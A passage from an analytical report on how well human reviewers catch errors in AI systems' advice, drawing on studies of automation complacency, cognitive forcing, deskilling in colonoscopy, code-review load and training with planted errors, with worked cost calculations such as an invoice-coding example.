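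That count treats all errors as equally harmful, although a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment. Leaving aside the time it takes, the review is worthwhile if the errors the physicians caught would have done, on average, more than about 2.2 times as much harm as the errors they added.

The exam format also favours CORA. The right answer is always among the options, and the questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. Chanda and colleagues tested the same model with open-ended questions based on case reports published after its training. With retrieval, it was right 62.2% of the time. The two formats are too different for an exact comparison, but a physician's own judgment could well matter more on cases like these.

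### From the laboratory to ordinary work

Hospitals can't simply apply these error rates to their own staff. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, makes this point about the mammography experiment because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. The planted errors were also frequent, at 12 in 40. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong so often, and their radiologists would have more chances to notice its faults. With a better system, they would see fewer errors but might check less carefully.

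The kind of error matters as well as the number. An AI tends to make mistakes on hard questions. Before seeing any advice, Chanda's physicians were right in 73% of the cases that CORA got right, but in only 52% of those it got wrong. Researchers who plant errors can put them anywhere, including in easy cases where an attentive reviewer should notice them. The catch rate for planted errors may therefore be higher than the rate in ordinary work if the errors are obvious, or lower if the researchers worked to make them plausible.

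Differences between working conditions in the study and in a clinic could also shift the results in either direction. Chanda and colleagues told their physicians not to consult coworkers or textbooks, though they could do so in a clinic. But the physicians also had to commit to their own answer and rate every citation before they could follow the advice, which few clinics would require. Nobody's health depended on their answers, and they never learned which of CORA's answers were wrong, so they couldn't get better at spotting its mistakes.

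Evidence from ordinary work seldom includes a catch rate. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues of computer-aided detection across a large population, in which the AUC was lower with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919). This suggests the harm isn't confined to laboratories, although the software was of an older kind.

In law, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. Lawyers, judges and people representing themselves increasingly use AI to draft legal documents, and whoever submitted each of these filings either didn't check the citations or missed the fabrication.

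But the count doesn't show how often people catch such errors, because a fabricated citation that a lawyer deletes before filing never appears in the court's records. The catch rate would be about 90% if people had caught the problem in another 9,000 drafts, but about 33% if they had caught it in another 500. Similarly, a law firm, a hospital or an online shop can calculate its reviewers' catch rate only if it finds out which advice was wrong, including the advice that nobody questioned.

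## What helps reviewers catch errors

A reviewer can miss an error because she lacks the facts, the time or any reason to object, and these failures need different remedies. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if she meets four requirements:

- **Causal power.** She can change the outcome. She cannot if the stop button is broken, or if her employer ignores objections as a matter of routine. With advice, it may be enough that she can disregard it and report the problem.
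- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant may notice mainly the facts that fit the score.
- **Self-control.** She can keep her attention on the job and carry out what she decides. Watching over a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who has to invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness has a conflict if the only way to be fair is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

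According to Sterz and colleagues, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result, and an effective overseer is a responsible person who also wants to do the job well. If so, a firm can't fairly blame a reviewer it gave no time or no say. Sterz and colleagues reached these requirements by argument and don't specify how much of each is enough, since that depends on the work.

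The requirements also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment with a drone that crashed, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. A reviewer without power may likewise stop feeling connected to the outcome.

Gaube and colleagues add that one reviewer should not have to do everything. They describe at least three layers of oversight. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a developer looks for a decline in accuracy over thousands of patients, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. Some errors are visible only across many cases, such as a hiring tool being slightly harsher on one group. Their framework includes a template for recording who watches what and who may intervene. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they noticed that two people shared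 the oversight and that each might leave it to the other.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards they preferred to focus on a subset, such as answers with full or zero marks, unusual answers, and students just below the pass mark.

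The participants then designed their own screens. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers and kept only a button to finish the whole task, because they didn't want to slip back into grading. Without those buttons, reviewers may leave no record of which answers they looked at. Faas and colleagues recorded how participants felt and what they designed, not how many of the AI's mistakes they found, so their study is better evidence of what reviewers will tolerate than of what helps them catch errors.

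A firm can act on all this by arranging six conditions for the reviewer, though the evidence for them is uneven.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Once a reviewer has read a plausible answer, she tends to look for evidence that fits it. If the engineer in the outage writes down her own suspicion before she opens the AI's message, she has something to compare the diagnosis with. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. Doctors already used some, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

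Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something that had few carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, helped them in five of the six versions of the task:

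- In two versions, participants saw the AI's suggestions and an explanation immediately. One of these also showed how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure.
- In three versions, participants had to do something before they saw the same material. They clicked a button to request it, waited 30 seconds, or made their own choice, which they could then revise.

Participants followed wrong suggestions significantly less often in the three forcing versions than in the two simple ones. They still sometimes followed a wrong suggestion when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. People who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more than others.

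This result pools three designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of judging first. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation only after deciding on their own.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, mentions a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who didn't enjoy mental effort. The physicians in Chanda's study also all made their own judgments before seeing the AI's advice, yet when the AI contradicted a correct answer, they still gave it up about a third of the time.

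Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice might even make people more likely to agree with it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists made a diagnosis and then consulted an AI, while six other physicians used it throughout. The specialists' final diagnoses agreed strongly with the AI's, while the other physicians agreed less with the AI and with each other. However, the groups were tiny, only the second included junior doctors, and agreeing with the AI is not a fault when it is right.

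*Beyond AI advice* tests a stricter arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement, so the person never has to judge the AI's advice. This was more accurate than showing people the advice in most comparisons, including one with more than 50,000 human choices in which the advice came with explanations. The exception was when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. People who received advice couldn't tell good advice from bad well enough, and overall they used it too little.

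Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 95% of the time, and each person is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the AI and the first person disagree in 14% of cases. A second person breaks the tie and is wrong in a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all cases. The AI and the first person agree on the wrong answer in another 0.5%, so the total error rate is 1.9%, compared with 5% for the AI alone. In practice, people and AI often fail on the same hard cases, so the gain would be smaller.

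The main drawback of having reviewers judge before they see the AI's advice is that they have to do the task themselves. Clinicians in Nairobi decided before the AI commented, which added little work because they had to examine the patient anyway. If the AI is meant to save that work, judging every item first cancels the saving, as happened when Faas's participants regraded every test.

### Making checking easier than redoing the task

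A reviewer with limited time weighs the effort of checking against the expected benefit. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), this tradeoff means people rely less on AI when verifying a recommendation takes less mental effort than solving the task. If checking takes as long as starting from scratch, reviewers are tempted to accept the recommendation without checking it.

Explanations often fail to help reviewers catch errors. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking was easier than doing the task alone. In other research, they made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that working through every explanation is tiring, so people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

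An explanation therefore has to make errors visible. Suppose the AI in the outage writes three fluent paragraphs on how a faulty release can use up database connections. They may be true of faulty releases in general without helping the engineer find out whether this release was to blame. A chart of connection errors over time, with the release marked at 1:55, lets her see in a few seconds that the errors started earlier. The chart is useful because it would look different if the diagnosis were right. Citations also need to make errors visible, since Chanda's physicians were easily misled by passages that seemed to fit.

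Designers can also divide a long answer into parts that a person can check separately. *AI Watchdog* cites work in which an AI broke a data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit, and users became better at verifying and steering the results. This layout might have exposed the fruit-fly mistake, because "use one fly to represent the group" would have appeared on its own line.

Checking an analysis program's assurances separately also seems to help language models that review code, at least sometimes. Liu and Gao found that instructions to treat the assurances with suspicion did not reliably help. When they had a model verify each assurance in a separate step and then showed it which ones had failed, its accuracy when given false assurances rose by 12 percentage points. A second model's gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

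Most of the work falls to the designer, who has to know which errors are likely and what would reveal them. The engineer's chart reveals a mistaken date but not a cause that the AI never considered.

### Showing uncertainty that is accurate

If an AI marks which of its answers are doubtful, a reviewer can spend her time on those. One participant in Faas's study wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, because her help was most needed there. But the confidence ratings have to be accurate, so that about 90% of the answers marked as 90% certain are right.

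How much an AI's uncertainty marks help a reviewer depends on how many of the errors they cover. The reviewer from the earlier examples has about 33 hours to check 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. At two minutes each, she catches 30 errors. If the AI marks 200 recommendations as uncertain, she can spend eight minutes on each of those and thirty seconds on each of the rest in the same total time. Assuming she catches 85% of errors with eight minutes and 20% with thirty seconds, she catches 36 if the marked group contains 40 of the 50 errors. If the AI marks recommendations at random, the group contains only about 10 errors, and she catches about 16 or 17, compared with the 30 she would catch by ignoring the marks.

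Sterz and colleagues report that experiments on confidence scores have had inconsistent results. In Buçinca's study, the forcing functions outperformed the simple designs, including one that showed a confidence score. A reviewer who sees a score such as 70% knows to be careful but not what to look for.

A more promising method gives the reviewer a short list of answers instead of a single answer with a confidence score. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system can decide alone. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose freely. In an advisory system, a person could also decide the cases with only one proposed answer. The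 guarantee holds on average over many cases, so a particular set can still omit the right answer, and a reviewer restricted to that set cannot choose it.

Faas and colleagues suggest showing the AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, which might give reviewers a better sense of the AI's strengths and weaknesses than showing its certainty beside every answer. However certainty is displayed, the firm has to compare it with the AI's actual results, and do so again when the model or the work changes.

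### Enough time for each item

These methods only help reviewers who have time to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Ten months later, they had nearly doubled it, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

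Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company filled the gap largely with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
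| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it later had about 310. If the shares apply to the same periods, the number with a human comment grew from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed grew from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment.

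The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, stayed flat, but this is almost no evidence about review quality, because the rate also stays up when reviewers stop objecting. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is better evidence, because developers would have had to reverse more code if the thinner review had let through a lot of plainly broken code. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

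He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. A reversal records only a fault that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change. Suppose 5% of changes are faulty and the share that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%. The number of faulty changes that pass review then rises from 20 to 35 per 1,000 changes. If one in ten of those leads to a reversal, reversals rise from 2 to 3.5 per 1,000, which a firm could easily mistake for ordinary variation. The flat reversal rates could also mean that the automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or that the earlier human reviews never caught much.

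Other projects show a similar decline, but mostly where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before developers used such tools, to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that stayed active. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people in open-source projects did not explicitly review most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI before closing them, so a merged change is weak evidence that somebody checked it.

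Reviewers can take on more work without spending less time on each item. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years. With AI, they handled more scans while the time per scan stayed stable. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in its first year, so they weren't just approving its findings. The study has not yet separated the AI's effect from other changes at the hospitals, and it doesn't report how often the rejections were correct.

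Experimental evidence on the effects of time pressure is also less clear than one might expect. In Rosbach's study, a ten-second countdown did not make pathology experts switch from right answers to wrong ones more often, though the wrong answers were further off. The case for giving reviewers adequate time rests partly on the simple fact that they need time to read the evidence.

A firm that can't hire more reviewers can give its existing reviewers fewer items. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, setting targets for review depth as well as output, and tracking the code that people no longer look at.

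### Learning which judgments were wrong

Reviewers improve only if they find out about their mistakes. In an outage, the engineer soon learns whether the diagnosis was right by seeing whether payments resume, but a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see, and Faas and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how many of the AI's errors they have found. Both recommendations are expert judgment, and neither group tested whether feedback helps reviewers catch more errors.

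Feedback takes more work than it seems to, because somebody has to establish the right answer. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of good advice accepts about 922 of 1,000 recommendations, and only 20 of those are wrong. If a colleague rechecks 100 of the accepted recommendations at random, he will find about two errors. She would learn more from a recheck of her roughly 78 rejections, because the advice was right in about 48 of them.

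Reviewers need to hear about both the bad advice they approve and the good advice they reject. Approved errors tend to cause trouble and come to light, while needless rejections usually go unnoticed. Reviewers who learn only of the errors they let through may become more suspicious of everything without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Practice on planted errors would give them quicker feedback, since their firm already knows where the errors are.

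### Rejecting without a penalty

Reviewers can often accept advice with one click, but rejecting it takes much more work. Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that a reviewer who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if she can't explain well why she doubts it. They also expect accountability to make reviewers more attentive, so it may be best to require an equally short reason for accepting or rejecting advice.

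Managers can impose the penalty, as they did on the Polish advisers whose superiors discouraged overrides and on the Penda clinicians whose ignored warnings counted against them. The penalty can also be the reviewer's own guilt. One of Faas's participants looked for answers that the AI had marked too generously and felt bad about taking points away from students.

Removing the penalty makes a reviewer more willing to object but no better at telling good advice from bad. In signal detection terms, it changes her response bias but not her sensitivity. If it raises the reviewer's catch rate from 60% to 80%, it also raises her false rejection rate from 5% to about 15%. Per 1,000 recommendations, she catches 10 more errors and rejects about 90 more pieces of good advice. If each false rejection wastes ten minutes, the change is worthwhile only if missing an error wastes at least an hour and a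 half more than catching it.

### An invoice assistant, step by step

An accounts department uses an AI that reads suppliers' invoices and suggests which account each belongs to, such as "repairs" or "machinery". The clerk sees the supplier, the amount, the suggested account and a button marked "approve". The button copies the account into her form, but she posts the invoice herself, so the system is still advisory. She handles 1,000 invoices a month, spending about 12 seconds on each, and the AI suggests the wrong account for 50 of them.

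The AI suggests filing one €4,800 invoice under "repairs". Most of the sum is for a new compressor, which belongs under "machinery", and a small part is for first-year maintenance. The clerk recognises the supplier, which often does repairs for the firm, and clicks "approve".

The department could redesign the review to meet all six conditions. The minutes in the table are assumptions, averaged over all 1,000 invoices.

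| Change | Added minutes per invoice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk chooses an account before seeing the suggestion, but only for 200 invoices that are large or uncertain (2 minutes each) | 0.4 | Experiments, with mixed results |
| The screen shows the invoice lines and their amounts beside the definition of the suggested account | 0.3 | Experiments on ease of checking |
| The AI marks doubtful suggestions, and the department checks that the marks are accurate | About 0, as the monthly check below covers it | Experiments, with inconsistent results |
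| Managers drop the hourly target | 0 beyond the time above | Field data on thinner review, and logic |
| A senior accountant codes 60 random invoices a month independently, then discusses the differences with the clerk | 0.2 | Expert judgment |
| Choosing another account takes one click and no report | About 0 | Expert judgment |

Under the new arrangement, the clerk has to code the €4,800 invoice herself first, because it is large. She reads it and picks "machinery". When the suggestion appears, the screen also shows €4,600 for the compressor and €200 for maintenance, so she has good reason to keep her answer.

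The average time per invoice rises from 0.2 minutes to 1.1, and the monthly total from 3 hours 20 minutes to 18 hours 20 minutes. If coding an invoice without AI takes two minutes, the department still saves 15 hours a month. If it had made the clerk judge first on all 1,000 invoices, the review would have taken longer than doing the work by hand.

The extra 15 hours are worthwhile if catching more errors saves at least as much time later. If the catch rate rises from 30% to 70%, the clerk catches 20 more errors a month, and these must save at least 45 minutes each on average, ignoring any change in false rejections. A compressor in the wrong account could easily take that long to correct if an auditor finds it after the year's accounts are closed. A €30 box of paper in the wrong account would not, so the department could keep the bare button for such invoices.

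The rise in the catch rate from 30% to 70% is also an assumption, and the department would have to test it. Sixty random invoices contain about three of the AI's errors. The senior accountant would find about two of them still in the approved work at a 30% catch rate, and about one at 70%. It would take many months of checks to distinguish between the two rates.

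## How complacency and loss of skill set in

A reviewer who catches most of an AI system's errors in her first month may catch a much smaller share a year later, even if the system has improved. The improvement may be part of the cause. When the advice is usually right, she turns her attention to other work and needs stronger evidence before she believes she has found an error. She may also get worse at finding errors if she stops looking for them herself.

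### Attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share it detected either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine noticed the malfunctions it missed much less often than those with a changing one.

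The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't prove that an excellent system makes people more complacent than a mediocre one. It does show how quickly complacency can develop, although participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Most reviewers of AI advice have other work competing for their attention, like the engineer in the outage, who has to keep her colleagues informed.

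*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains complacency by where people direct their attention. The review found that complacency affected experts as well as novices and that neither practice nor instruction overcame it. A firm therefore can't solve the problem by choosing senior reviewers and telling them to be careful.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how complacency reinforces itself. Each correct piece of advice raises the reviewer's trust, so she checks a little less. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to keep checking less. A failure lowers her trust by more than a correct piece of advice raises it, so she checks more.

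They tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an aid named the cause, and the students could check its diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The computer recorded which readings they opened and for how long. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 students followed it. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to show that the diagnosis was wrong. The students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings, while those who missed it had not. Of the students who worked without an aid, 92.9% diagnosed the same fault correctly.

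Some students in this experiment had an aid that only named the fault, others had one that also recommended what to do, and others had one that carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The wrong diagnosis misled students in all three groups, and they were no better at noticing the aid's mistakes when it could not act.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues questioned 88 students immediately after they had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 11 who had accepted it, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A firm that counts how often its engineers click on an AI's citations would not detect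 this kind of failure.

Two academics at the Wharton business school named a related problem "cognitive surrender" in 2026. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes their description of a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Such a person no longer has an opinion of her own to compare with the advice. The description fits the students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, but it doesn't show how often this happens at work.

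A reviewer who lets an error through isn't necessarily complacent. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that errors attributed to complacency may often come from how people decide under uncertainty, which depends on the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. A radiologist may study a difficult scan carefully and still misjudge it. Manzey's records of what people opened are valuable because they distinguish people who didn't check from people who checked and still got it wrong.

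In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, after a run of correct advice, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. When an engineer receives no diagnosis, she knows she has to find one herself.

### Rare errors need stronger evidence

Even a reviewer whose attention never drifts may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching for a target among other objects missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare than when they were common.

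Signal detection theory suggests one reason. If errors are rare, most of the reviewer's suspicions will be false, so it makes sense for her to demand more evidence before she objects. To keep costs as low as possible, she should reject a piece of advice only if the evidence in front of her is more than β times as likely when the advice is wrong as when it is right, where

β = [(1 − e) / e] × [F / (H − R)]

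As before, e is the error rate, F the cost of a false rejection, H the cost of a passed error and R the cost of correcting a caught one. Suppose H − R is ten times F. Then β is 0.9 when 10% of the advice is wrong and 9.9 when 1% is wrong, so she should demand evidence eleven times as strong in the second case.

With the ideal threshold for each error rate, the reviewer in the earlier examples, whose d′ is about 1.9, would catch about 84% of errors at an error rate of 10% and about 40% at an error rate of 1%. The share of good advice she rejects would also fall, from 19% to 1.6%. She would catch a smaller share of errors because she had adjusted sensibly to better advice, not because she had become lazy or less able.

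It is uncertain how far the results on visual search carry over to reading. A person searching for a knife in a suitcase knows roughly what a knife looks like, but a false claim about the cause of an outage can look just like a true one. A reader also has to follow an argument, not only scan for something out of place. The threshold argument should still apply, because it requires only a yes-or-no judgment on uncertain evidence. But miss rates from visual search are not reliable estimates for reviewers of written advice.

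### Unused skill

Much of the evidence on fading skill comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video and the doctor decides what to do about them. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured how doctors perform without AI after they have become used to it. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, and counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

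The 95% confidence interval for the fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. Detection may also have changed with the season or declined for an unrelated reason.

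*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
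|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but their patients in the last phase were somewhat different. After adjustment, the doctors' odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before they had used AI (odds ratio 1.03). The software helped them while it was on but had no measurable lasting effect on their skill. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, learned to avoid the mistakes that their tool flagged, but Penda coached them and the tool's warnings included explanations, whereas the Norwegian software only pointed out polyps.

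The Norwegian study was prospective and followed the same doctors, which makes it stronger than the Polish one in some respects. But it doesn't rule out a loss of skill, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. And the measure leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it wouldn't reveal a decline in finding those. Together, the two studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but don't establish that it happens.

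Manzey's first experiment is more encouraging about advisory systems. When the students went back to working without an aid, those whose aid had only diagnosed or recommended had improved with practice about as much as those who never had one. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs did not improve in the same way at stabilising the system by hand. None of the groups lost skill at diagnosis. But the experiment lasted only hours, and Manzey and colleagues warn that it may underestimate the effects over months or years.

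### When the advice improves

Better advice can make a firm safer while making its reviewer less useful. Suppose the error rate of an AI's advice falls from 10% to 1%, and the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 80% to 30% because errors are rarer and she pays less attention. The 80% and 30% figures are assumptions, though they are close to the results of the threshold calculation.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | At first | Later |
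|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 10 |
| Caught | 80 | 3 |
| Passed | 20 (2.0%) | 7 (0.7%) |

About a third as many errors now get through as before, even though the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 80% to 30%. At her old rate, only two errors would get through instead of seven. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations still takes her about 33 hours. To justify that time, each error she catches must now save more than 11 hours, up from 25 minutes at first.

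A smaller improvement in the advice could leave the firm worse off. If the error rate falls only to 5% and the catch rate still drops to 30%, 35 errors per 1,000 get through, compared with 20 before. At that catch rate, the firm gains only if the error rate falls below about 2.9%.

### Training on the system's failures

Telling reviewers that a system can fail does little, but letting them experience a failure can help a lot. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 students on the same kind of life-support simulation for *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid might fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the test that followed, it missed two faults and later gave a wrong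 diagnosis.

| Share of students who made the error | Only warned | Warned, and had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The training made students much less likely to overlook the first fault that the aid missed. By the second, students without this training had nearly caught up, apparently because they had learned the same lesson from the first. A firm might let staff learn this lesson on the job if a first failure would do little harm, but the training is much more valuable if that failure could kill a patient.

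But training on missed faults didn't protect anyone from wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report the reverse from an earlier experiment, in which students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. The students seem to have learned to distrust only one function of the aid. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure the firm is worried about, and it can't include kinds nobody has thought of.

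Manzey and colleagues found that people who had received a wrong diagnosis from an aid were less likely to follow a later one. In their second experiment, half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two students in this group (4.5%) followed it, compared with nine (20.4%) of those who had seen only correct ones. Because these numbers are so small, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

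The early failure affected the students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Students who experienced it largely regained their trust over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the other students. This is good for the firm, which wants reviewers to keep checking but doesn't need them to dislike the system. However, the session lasted only about two hours, so we don't know whether the habit would last through a month of correct advice.

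The training mostly takes staff time. Bahner's students attended two four-hour sessions, which included practice in diagnosing faults by hand and the test. A firm with ten engineers would spend up to 80 working hours on a similar programme, and would have to repeat at least part of it if the effect wears off or a new version of the AI fails in different ways.

### Planted errors as practice

Planted errors turn this training into part of the daily work. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray picture of a real bag, and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. For written advice, a firm could change the account that its AI suggests for an invoice, or attach a citation that doesn't support the claim. The reviewer learns at once whether she caught the error. (Planted errors can also measure her catch rate.)

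The early wrong diagnosis in Manzey's experiment is the closest any of these experiments came to a planted error. The result is promising, but it came from a single failure in a laboratory and does not establish whether planting errors regularly would keep people alert for years. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, or dismiss a real error as a test.

The threshold calculation suggests that planted errors can also take up a lot of the reviewer's time. Suppose 1% of real advice is wrong, and the firm adds 100 planted errors to every 1,000 recommendations. About 10% of the recommendations the reviewer reads are now wrong. If she adjusts her threshold to match, she catches about eight of the ten real errors instead of four, but she also rejects about 184 pieces of good advice instead of 15. At ten minutes for each false rejection and two minutes to read each planted error,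 this takes about 31 extra hours. To make up for that time, each additional real error she catches must save about seven hours.

In that example, a missed error loses the firm only 100 minutes more than a caught one, so planting errors would leave the firm worse off. Planting errors would be worthwhile in fields such as medicine, where a missed error does far more harm, or where the reviewer sets her threshold too high because the harm falls on someone else. It also works better if she misses errors because her attention has drifted, since reading carefully again can help her catch more errors without rejecting more good advice.

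A firm must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted error. With invoices, the software can correct the entry before the clerk posts it. During a real outage, a deliberately false diagnosis would be reckless, because the shop would lose sales while the engineer worked out that it was a test. She should instead practise on records of past outages, where false leads waste only her time.

### Regular work without the AI

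The Straits Times notes that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their skills. Returning a task to people from time to time can also counter complacency, since they have to look at the raw information again. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-understood remedy.

In the Polish study, the 19 doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after their four centres introduced it, or about 34 each. If the fall in their detection rate was a real loss of skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it. They may have done too little, or practice may help little when nobody tells doctors which adenomas they missed.

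The extra time needed to practice without AI depends on how much time the AI saves. The accounts clerk needs two minutes to code an invoice by hand and 1.1 minutes on average under the redesigned review, so coding 50 of her 1,000 monthly invoices without AI takes an extra 45 minutes a month. She already gets some of this practice from the 200 invoices she codes before she sees the suggestion.

In medicine, having doctors practise without AI may harm patients. The inexperienced doctors in Norway found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of colonoscopies with AI, compared with 31.9% beforehand. On those figures, doctors who switched the software off for practice would find such polyps in about eight fewer patients in every 100. A hospital could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, but it would have to test whether the skill transfers to live ones.

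A firm that relies on its reviewers to notice what an AI has left out still needs people who can find a fault without being told where to look, even if Google is right that it isn't worth preserving manual skills that can't scale.

### What an advisory stage teaches over time

The argument for starting with advice assumes that people learn to supervise a system while its mistakes still do little harm. They have the most mistakes to learn from when the system is new and often wrong. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and an engineer who reviews one diagnosis a night catches 80% of its errors, she catches one about every twelve days. If those rates fall to 1% and 30%, she catches one about every eleven months and gets used to agreeing on the other nights.

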